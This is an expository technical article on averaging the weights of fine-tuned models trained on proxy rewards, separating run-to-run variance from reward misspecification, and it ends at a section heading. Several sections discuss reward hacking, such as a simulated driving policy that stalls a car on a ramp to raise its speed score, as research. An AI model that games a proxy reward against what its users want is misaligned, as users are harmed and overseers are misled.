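# Averaging fine-tuned models under an uncertain reward: reducing variance versus reducing reward misspecification

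## Background: two ways a model trained on a reward can miss the target

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks into one. The networks must have the same architecture, and each parameter of the combined network is the mean, or weighted mean, of the matching parameters in the originals. The combined network takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Developers use the technique on language models, image generators and other generative models after fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a general pre-trained model to a particular purpose.

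Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring function grades them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The resulting model can disappoint its users for two reasons. The scoring function may be wrong, in which case even a flawless training run teaches the wrong behaviour. Or the scoring function may be fine, but the training run produces a poor model by chance.

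Averaging models that all trained on the same score (a "model soup") removes some of the random variation between training runs. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Rame, Couairon and colleagues proposed averaging models that each trained on a different score, hoping to correct errors in the score as well. These models also come from different runs, so any improvement from averaging them could come from reducing random variation or from correcting the score.

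### Training on a proxy reward

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually follows. The resulting model already writes fluent and mostly relevant text. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In one training step, the policy samples several outputs for each prompt in a batch, each output receives a reward $R(x,y)$, and an update to $\theta$ raises the probability of the outputs that did well. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, an output does well if its reward is above the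 average for the outputs sampled from the same prompt.

$R$ is a proxy reward, a stand-in for something nobody can compute directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sources. Human annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which output people prefer. An AI judge can replace the annotators. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run unit tests. Image captioning also has older text metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a caption shares with captions that people wrote.

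The standard training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own outputs; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model considered unlikely. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of that movement.

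The penalty exists because the proxy is unreliable far from the reward model's training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable.

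For a given prompt the objective has an exact solution, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call an exponential tilt of the starting model:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If output $a$ scores higher than output $b$ by exactly $\beta$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $e$ (about 2.7) times their value in the reference model. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

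Some recent recipes for checkable tasks drop the penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of GRPO without it and cites other large training reports that also omit it. Other recipes keep the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. It also notes that without a penalty the optimum is degenerate, meaning that all the probability goes to the top-scoring outputs, however odd they are.

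With the penalty, a reward, a reference model and a $\beta$ together determine a single optimal policy. A trained model can therefore miss the target because the reward makes the wrong policy optimal, or because the training run did not reach the optimal policy.

### When the reward is wrong

The user's reward, $\hat R$, is the score that would express what the model's users want. Rame and colleagues point out that it is usually unspecified until the model is in use, so developers can only optimise a proxy. Reward misspecification is the systematic difference between the proxy and $\hat R$, which recurs every time training is repeated on the same proxy.

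Wang and colleagues call a proxy reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the user. The objective above also depends on how far apart the scores are. Matching the user's ranking therefore helps but isn't quite enough, because two rewards that rank every output identically can still space the scores differently and so tilt the reference model by different amounts.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards by what is wrong with them and illustrates each kind with road traffic. In this example, the true aim is to keep commutes short while avoiding hard acceleration, which wastes fuel.

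- *Misweighting* puts the wrong weights on the right criteria. The proxy counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too lightly, and emissions rise.
- An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong criterion for the right concept. The proxy measures congestion by average vehicle speed instead of average commute time.
- A misspecification of *scope* measures over too narrow a domain. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

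Average speed and average commute time are nearly interchangeable measures when the policy is weak, but they can diverge when it is stronger. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway where a learned policy drives a car that has to merge from a ramp. Small policy networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed went up. Average commute time got worse because the stopped car made no progress.

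Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxy rewards across four simulated environments. With five of them, the true reward dropped as the policy became more capable. Those five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to conclude that some types of misspecification generally cause this drop more often than others.

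When continued optimisation keeps raising the proxy reward while the user's reward falls, the outcome is called *reward hacking*. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Checking the proxy before optimising it does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues measured, hacking occurred even though the proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation. A toy example from Dandapanthula and colleagues shows how this can happen. The reference model produces either one good output or one of a set of bad outputs, which have a total probability of, for example, 1%. The user's reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the proxy mistakenly gives the bad ones +1. The proxy's mean squared error on samples from the reference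 model is only 0.04, because bad outputs are rare. Optimising the proxy with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, so the optimal policy produces bad outputs more than 99% of the time.

### When the run is unlucky

Run-to-run variance is the spread of results among training runs that use the same reward and differ only in chance factors. An appendix to *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, describes three runs that began from byte-identical weights and differed only in the random seed. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order, and which outputs the policy sampled. Run-to-run variance also includes differences caused by hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, when developers try several settings with the same reward.

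Training runs with the same reward and settings can end with very different results. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Four such runs of plain GRPO ended at accuracies of 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%. Two runs learned the task and two collapsed, so the mean of 26.4% is not close to the accuracy of any run. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues repeated a heavily tuned recipe three times at large scale and put the margin of error on its eventual pass rate at ±0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Run-to-run variance thus depends heavily on how stable the recipe is, and it should be measured by repeating the run rather than assumed.

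Results also vary with the draw of training data, not only with the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports results for three independent draws of training data crossed with eight seeds, in three settings. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most came from the data draw and an unexplained residual, so a team that varies only the seed may underestimate how much its result could have varied.

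Chance variation this large is easily mistaken for an effect of the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, using two rewards with three seeds each. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct; the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's own written reasoning. After training, the measured dependence on reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the plain reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the bonus. The means differ by about 0.06, while the three runs on the plain reward span 0.18. Someone who had made only the third run of each would have concluded that the bonus reduced this dependence.

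More runs would settle such questions, but the number needed can be large. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points and the real difference between two rewards is 2 points, the usual sample-size formula (80% power, 5% significance) gives nearly a hundred runs per reward.

Here, "variance" means run-to-run variance, the unwanted differences between separate finished models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use "reward variance" for the spread of scores among the outputs that one policy samples for one prompt. That spread is useful for training. They prove that training becomes very slow when a reward model gives a policy's likely outputs nearly the same score, because the gradient is then very small.

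### Both errors in one dimension

A toy example shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let a model be a single number $\theta$, and let the right value be 0. The user's reward is $-\theta^2$, minus the squared distance to the right point, so the user's loss is $\theta^2$. Training on the proxy heads for a different point, $b$, which is the proxy's error. Take $b = 2$. (Any pull from the KL penalty is already included in $b$.) A single run stops at $\theta = b + \varepsilon$, where the chance error $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss of one run is

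$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b+\varepsilon)^2\big] \;=\; b^2 + 2b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \;=\; 4 + 0 + 1 \;=\; 5.$$

Averaging $M$ independent runs on the same proxy doesn't change the error $b$, because every run shares it. The chance errors partly cancel, and the variance of their mean is $1/M$. The expected loss becomes $b^2 + 1/M$, which is 4.25 for four runs and approaches 4 as $M$ grows. The remaining 4 is four fifths of the original loss and comes from the reward, so adding runs can't reduce it.

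With two proxies, whose errors are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and one run on each, the expected loss of the average is

$$\Big(\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The second term is what any two independent runs would give. Everything else depends on how the proxies err relative to each other.

| What goes into the average | Loss from the reward | Loss from chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
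| One run, error +2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Four runs, error +2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Unlimited runs, error +2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One run each, errors +2 and −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One run each, errors +2 and +2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| One run each, errors +2 and +1 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| One run, error +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Errors of +2 and −2 cancel, leaving only the error due to chance. This could happen in the traffic example if one proxy gave acceleration too little weight and the other gave it too much. If both errors are +2, nothing cancels, and the loss is 4.5, the same as for two runs on a single proxy. Two proxies that both ignore the local streets share an error in this way, however different their formulas look.

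With errors of +2 and +1, the equally weighted average of the two models has an expected loss of 2.75, compared with 2 for the better proxy's model alone. Unequal weights cannot bring the loss below 2. If the worse proxy's model gets weight $\lambda$ and the better one's gets $1-\lambda$, the expected loss is $2 + 3\lambda^2$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 0$. A team that knew which proxy was better would therefore drop the other. Usually it does not know, and picking one of the two at random would give an expected loss of 3.5, so averaging the models is still a reasonable hedge.

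The arithmetic assumes that the runs' chance errors are independent and centred on the proxy's optimum. Runs that share training data or a flawed setting tend to err together. If the four runs' chance errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of the runs would lose 4.625 instead of 4.25. The errors of the collapsed runs that Pant and colleagues report do not appear to be centred on the proxy's optimum at all.

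Equal curvature is the other main assumption: both proxy rewards fall off equally steeply around their optima. It justifies giving both runs the same variance, since a flatter peak would plausibly hold a run less tightly. It also makes the average of two models coincide with the optimum of the average of their two rewards. An appendix by Rame and colleagues covers the general case, with rewards of the form $-\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)^2$. There the sum of the rewards with weights $\mu_i$ peaks at

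$$\frac{\sum_i \mu_i\eta_i\theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i\eta_i}.$$

If the peaks are at +2 and −2 and the first reward is three times as steep, the equally weighted sum peaks at +1, while the midpoint of the two models is still 0.

Real proxy rewards have unknown errors and measure several conflicting things at once. For example, a shorter image caption can raise BLEU, which rewards precision, and lower ROUGE, which rewards recall. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that cannot improve on one reward without getting worse on another. The best model on the front depends on the user's reward.

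*Reward mixing*, also called multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), aims for one such point by training a single model on a weighted sum of the rewards. Developers have to choose the weights before training, and changing them requires another training run.

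## What every weight average does, whichever rewards were used

Averaging finished models avoids having to choose the reward weights before training. But it only helps if the averaged network works, and the average of two arbitrary networks usually doesn't.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network might have one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by its input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its output weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results. With input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,-1)$, it outputs $x$. Swapping the two hidden units turns both pairs into $(-1,1)$ and leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the two networks' weights makes all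 four zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and two training runs from different random starts will settle on different orders. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, explain that such reorderings can put networks that compute the same function far apart in weight space. A language model's attention layers have more such symmetries. Whole heads can be reordered, and some matrices inside a head can change as long as their product, which is all that affects the output, stays the same.

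Rescaling causes a similar problem. A network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$ reproduces its input whenever $w_1 w_2 = 1$, so $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ are both perfect solutions. Their average, $(5.05,\,5.05)$, multiplies the input by about 25.5. More extreme pairs give larger errors, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives cases in which the error at points between two perfect solutions has no upper limit.

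According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line averaging commonly works when the units of one network are first reordered to match the other's, or when the networks share the early part of their training. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model meet the second condition. Each hidden unit has the same role in every copy when fine-tuning starts, and a short run changes that role only a little.

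*Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that this makes averaging plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works. The amount of shared training seems to matter. *Diffract* (2026) took models at different stages of pre-training, trained copies further on different material (mathematics, code, general text or instructions), and scored interpolations between the copies. After 20 billion tokens of shared pre-training, the interpolated models scored below the straight line between the two copies' scores. After 400 billion they were roughly on the line, and after 4 trillion they were above it, slightly for a 1-billion-parameter model and clearly for a 7-billion-parameter one. At every stage, though, training one model directly on the mixed data worked better than interpolating.

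### Linear mode connectivity

The straight line between the two scores is also the yardstick in the formal definition. For two trained networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ (lower is better), Tran and colleagues give the usual definition of the loss barrier:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{t\in[0,1]}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(t\theta_A+(1-t)\theta_B\big)-t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)-(1-t)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big].$$

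The barrier $B$ is the largest amount by which the loss of any model on the straight line between two networks' weights exceeds the linear interpolation of the two networks' losses. If the networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, the interpolated loss at the midpoint is 0.3, so a midpoint model with a loss of 0.9 puts the barrier at 0.6 or more. Linear mode connectivity holds when $B$ is approximately zero.

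Rame and colleagues extend the definition to $N$ models, each fine-tuned on its own reward. It then requires

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

for every reward $R_k$ and all non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on the first reward and 0.4 on the second, and the other model scores the reverse. Their midpoint must then score at least 0.6 on both.

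This requirement is modest, because a developer could get an expected 0.6 on both rewards without averaging, by sending each prompt to one of the two models at random. An average that only just meets the condition never beats the better of the two models on any single reward. Connectivity therefore shows that averaging did no damage, but any claim of improvement needs further evidence.

### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

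One reason to expect more is that averaging the weights of models that are close together approximates prediction ensembling, which means running several models and averaging their outputs. Rame and colleagues show this by adapting earlier proofs.

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's prediction for input $x$, for instance the log-probability of some output. Write $\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2$ for the averaged weights and $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$ for the difference between the two models. The first model then sits at $\theta_\lambda+\lambda\delta$ and the second at $\theta_\lambda-(1-\lambda)\delta$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_\lambda$ gives

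$$f(x,\theta_1)=f(x,\theta_\lambda)+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_\lambda)^{\top}\delta+O(\|\delta\|^2),$$

$$f(x,\theta_2)=f(x,\theta_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_\lambda)^{\top}\delta+O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

Now multiply the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$, and add them. The gradient terms become $+\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and $-\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the same quantity, so they cancel:

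$$(1-\lambda)f(x,\theta_1)+\lambda f(x,\theta_2)=f(x,\theta_\lambda)+O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

The left side is the ensemble's prediction, and the right side is the averaged network's prediction plus an error on the order of the squared distance between the models. Expanding to second order gives the error's leading term, $\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. Doubling the distance in a given direction quadruples this term.

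If the reward varies smoothly with the predictions, the rewards of the two combinations also differ by an amount of order $\|\delta\|^2$. This condition holds for the expected reward of sampled text, but not for the score of text generated by always choosing the most probable token, because a tiny change in probabilities can change which token is chosen.

The derivation doesn't depend on which rewards the models were trained on, so it covers both same-reward and different-reward averaging. It applies equally to averaging reward models. It shows only that the averaged network behaves much like the ensemble, not that the ensemble is any good. The match is also approximate. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that the ensemble scored higher than the averaged network but took twice the compute to run.

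The approximation fails when $\delta$ is long in directions where the network's predictions curve strongly. In the example with the swapped hidden units, each network's weight vector has length 2 and the two networks are 4 apart. Longer training and strongly opposed rewards both tend to increase the distance between fine-tuned models' weights. Rame and colleagues tested longer training by doubling the number of epochs for news summarisation and captioning, and averaging still worked.

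### Connectivity after reinforcement learning

Most of the early evidence for connectivity came from supervised learning. Rame and colleagues then tested it on models trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards, and found that the inequality held across text generation, captioning, image generation and simulated walking. However, they trained their language models gently, for one or two epochs with a KL penalty, and updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen original weights.

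In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) studied two models that were much further apart. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on four tasks in sequence, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies scores randomly perturbed copies of the model and moves the weights towards the perturbations that did well. After the first task, GRPO had moved the weights by 1.00 and evolution strategies had moved them by 87.28, in a direction nearly orthogonal to GRPO's. The researchers then tested three evenly spaced models between the two and found no significant barrier, as accuracy stayed close to or above the straight line between the two models' accuracies.

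Their explanation is that evolution strategies mostly move at random along directions that hardly affect the task. This movement makes $\delta$ much longer but adds very little to $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The distance between two models is therefore a poor predictor of a barrier unless one also knows how much the predictions curve between them. Both methods optimised the same rewards, so the result gives little evidence about models trained on different ones.

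A shared starting point is not enough either. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained simulated robots on a fixed dataset, then continued training each policy with live interaction. They measured the reward along the line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. In a kitchen task and a door-opening task, every established method they tried left a valley of low reward between the two. Their own training method, which changes how the network that estimates future reward learns, removed the valley. In a hopping task, three of the four methods showed no valley to begin with. These policies had no broad pre-training, which may partly explain the failures.

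Averaging can fail for language models too. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which language models that are not linearly connected generalise by different strategies. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared adapters trained by different methods for mathematical reasoning on fixed data. One adapter was trained with RIFT and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Between these two, the loss rose steeply beyond the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64, while between some other pairs it changed steadily. The loss measured how well a model predicts the correct answer immediately after the question, which puts models that reason at length, such as the DPO one, at a disadvantage. *Weight-Space Geometry* nevertheless concludes that interpolation destroyed the solution even after some allowance for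 length.

### Do models trained by reinforcement learning merge better?

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with each method. They then merged the resulting models in pairs and measured how much of each skill the merged models retained. The table shows the results for plain weight averaging. Each "averaged" score is the mean over all the pairs that include the model for that task.

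| Task | Supervised: alone | Averaged | Change | GRPO: alone | Averaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 52.0 | −16% | 64.6 | 62.1 | −4% |
| Code | 60.5 | 56.0 | −7% | 65.6 | 61.7 | −6% |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 49.2 | −23% | 90.0 | 84.4 | −6% |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 30.8 | −64% | 85.2 | 37.8 | −56% |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.6 | −2% | 55.7 | 54.4 | −2% |
| Mean | 65.1 | 47.9 | −26% | 72.2 | 60.1 | −17% |

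(The paper prints a supervised mean of 61.5 and hence a drop of 22%, but its five task scores average 65.1.)

The gap was wider with TIES, a merging method that discards each model's smallest weight changes and, where the models' changes to a weight differ in direction, keeps only those in the prevailing direction. The mean drop was 23% for supervised models and 7% for GRPO models. The pattern also held for other algorithms and model sizes. On the first three tasks, plain averaging led to a drop of 12% for supervised models, compared with 6% for models trained with PPO and 4% for those trained with REINFORCE++, two other reinforcement learning algorithms. With a 24-billion-parameter base model, the drops were smaller, at 5.6% for supervised models and 1.7% for GRPO models.

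Ren and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to smaller weight changes. Supervised training on mathematics moved the weights a distance of 6.50, and GRPO moved them 0.78. This is partly because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, which require less adjustment of the weights than text from elsewhere. Supervised training on correct answers sampled from the model itself moved the weights 2.36.

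The other part is that GRPO scales each update by how far an output's reward differs from the average for its prompt. Once nearly all outputs earn the same reward, the updates shrink, whereas supervised training keeps updating the model at the same strength. Ren and colleagues also found that removing the below-average outputs from training made the models merge less well.

Moving a supervised model in a random direction did little harm, while moving it equally far towards its merging partner hurt it noticeably. The damage therefore comes from conflict between the two models' changes rather than from general fragility in supervised models.

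The GRPO and supervised runs also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. The GRPO runs used a fifth of the supervised learning rate and a small KL penalty, and they followed a preliminary round of supervised training on mathematics, code and instruction following. If all the GRPO models started from the model this round produced, averaging would have pulled them back towards a model that could already do three of the five tasks. This may partly explain the results in the table, since GRPO's advantage is largest on mathematics and instruction following, which the preliminary round covered. It can't be the full explanation, because with TIES the GRPO models also lost far less than the supervised models on logic puzzles (24% against 58%), which the round did not cover.

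Ren and colleagues did not compare supervised and GRPO models that had moved equally far. Their results show that models from these reinforcement learning recipes merge better, but not whether this is because of reinforcement learning itself or just because the models moved a shorter distance.

### The shortened update

Averaging pulls models back towards their starting point in every case, whatever rewards they trained on. Call the starting weights $\theta_0$ and write $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ for the update that run $i$ made. The average of $M$ models is $\theta_0+\bar\tau$, where $\bar\tau$ is the mean of the updates. If every update has length 1 and they are all orthogonal to each other, the cross terms vanish and

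$$\|\bar\tau\|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|\tau_i\|^2=\frac{M}{M^2}=\frac1M .$$

The mean update therefore has length $1/\sqrt M$. With four models, the average is half as far from the start as any one of them, and it has moved only a quarter of the way along each model's update.

If the updates instead have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the averaged update is $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)c)/M}$ times as long as a single update. With four models, this factor is 0.79 at $c=0.5$ and reaches 1 only when the updates are identical.

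*DisTaC* (2025) reports that updates from fine-tuning on different tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal. It also reports that when one update was five to seven times as long as usual, it dominated the merged model, and performance fell by up to 14%.

Ren and colleagues' results show how much the shortening can lower scores. Besides plain averaging, they tried task arithmetic, which adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor. For two models, plain averaging is equivalent to a factor of 0.5; they used 0.7. This raised the GRPO models' scores on all five tasks, including from 37.8 to 60.7 on logic puzzles, and cut their mean loss from 17% to 8%. Much of these models' loss under plain averaging therefore came from the short update. For the supervised models, only the puzzle score improved by more than half a point, so their other losses must have come mostly from conflict.

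*Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026), which combines models through rotations of their weights, calls the same problem "magnitude collapse". Its best variant restores the lost magnitude after averaging. Other methods shorten the update further on purpose. Model Stock, for example, averages the models and then moves the result towards the starting model, going further when the updates agree less. For twelve updates of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.05, plain averaging leaves a length of 0.36, and Model Stock reduces that to 0.14. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested Model Stock on publicly available fine-tuned models and found that the merged models barely differed from the starting model in weights or in performance.

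Whether the shortening is a loss depends on what cancels. When all the runs use the same reward, chance errors cancel, so the update gets shorter because the variance falls. Averaging runs trained on different rewards also cancels whatever each run learned only from its own reward.

### Moving one model back towards its start

A shorter update can make a model better for its users even if no chance error cancels and the reward stays as wrong as before. The optimal policy from the previous section shows how. Take one trained model and keep only a fraction $s$ of its update. By the Taylor argument, with log-probabilities as the predictions, the result approximates a mixture of the two models' log-probabilities:

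$$\pi_s(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-s}\,\pi^{*}(y\mid x)^{s}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(s\,R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the policy that training would have produced with a KL penalty of $\beta/s$, so going halfway back to the start is like doubling the penalty.

In the earlier example of reward hacking, optimising the mistaken proxy raised the share of bad outputs from 1% to more than 99%. Under the formula, applying half the update gives a share of 60%, and applying a quarter gives 11%. These figures are only illustrative, because a shift this large makes the Taylor approximation less reliable. Shrinking the update lowers the share even though the proxy still ranks the bad outputs first and there was only one training run. Had the proxy been right, keeping only a quarter of the update would have lost most of the benefit of training.

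Scaling down one update also brings repeated runs closer together, but only because it shrinks the random error and the learned behaviour by the same factor.

The effect can be large in experiments on real models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on human preferences. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own highest-scoring answers. As the reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse.

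They then interpolated between the weights from before and after this training, and compared the result with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank adapters and several other remedies. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all of them. It beat early stopping, so an interpolated model is not equivalent to a checkpoint from partway through training.

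Later work found a similar benefit for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pre-trained models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. On a test of general knowledge, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 before tuning to 0.53 after. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%.

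Interpolating between the pre-trained and tuned versions recovered much of the calibration. It often improved accuracy too, and the larger Gemma models gained more than 4 percentage points over their tuned versions. On a set of difficult science questions, an interpolated Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, against 31.5% for the pre-trained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. However, toxicity rose as the models moved closer to the pre-trained version, which undid some of what tuning was for.

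Neither experiment averaged several independent runs or combined different rewards. If an average of four models forgets less, hacks its reward less or is better calibrated than the models that were averaged, that alone is not evidence that averaging reduced variance or corrected a misspecified reward. WARP, which averages policies trained on one reward, interpolates towards the initial model in a separate step, so that step's contribution can be measured.

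### A control for the shortened update

The confusion is especially likely when an experiment compares averaging runs trained on the same reward with averaging runs trained on different rewards. Same-reward runs probably make more similar updates. If four same-reward updates have an average cosine of 0.5 and four different-reward updates are orthogonal, the two averages are 0.79 and 0.5 times as far from the starting model as a single run. If the different-reward average then shows less reward hacking, the cause may be that it is closer to the starting model.

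A suitable control takes each single model and scales its update down to the length of the average's update:

$$\theta_i^{\text{control}}=\theta_0+\frac{\|\bar\tau\|}{\|\tau_i\|}\,\tau_i .$$

If the average does better on the user's reward than these shortened single models, combining the runs added something. Otherwise, the shortening explains the average's advantage. Applying the same adjustment to an average of same-reward runs and an average of different-reward runs then shows whether varying the rewards helped beyond the number of runs.

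Equal length in weight space does not guarantee an equal change in behaviour. The two models of Hoy and colleagues reached similar accuracy with updates that differed about 90-fold in length. It is therefore safer to match models on their KL divergence from the reference model, and better still to vary the scaling factor for every model and compare whole curves of the user's reward against KL divergence. Hoy and colleagues did something similar for single models when they moved from the starting weights along each update in steps, with random directions for comparison. Along the GRPO update, accuracy climbed quickly to the level of the trained model and dropped soon after passing it, so comparing models at just one length could easily mislead.

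## Averaging models trained on one reward: how variance falls and what remains

Averaging models trained on the same reward usually gives each model equal weight. Many developers already have suitable models, because they fine-tune on one objective with several settings and keep the copy that scores best on held-out data.

### Model soups

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models that this kind of search normally discards. In their best-known result, an average of fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a large image classifier, classified 90.94% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. The best single model in the search reached 90.78%, and the record at the time was 90.88%.

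A smaller experiment gives a better idea of where the gain comes from. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five test sets that differ from it, for instance by using sketches instead of photographs.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on the five other sets (%) |
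|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Equal-weight average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy average | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Prediction ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The equal-weight average was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, but 3.6 points better on the other test sets. The two best single models differed by half a point on ImageNet and four points on the other sets. Runs evidently differed more on unfamiliar images, so averaging had more variation to remove.

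Greedy averaging ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data, then adds each in turn, keeping it only if the average's held-out accuracy does not fall. In reinforcement learning, the held-out score would usually be the proxy reward. Greedy selection could drop runs that failed to learn, but it would also favour runs that exploited that reward.

Wortsman and colleagues also averaged pairs of models. The closer the two updates were to orthogonal, the more the averaged model's accuracy exceeded the pair's mean accuracy. This stopped working at high learning rates, where the ensemble beat the averaged model, presumably because the two models had moved too far apart.

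### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

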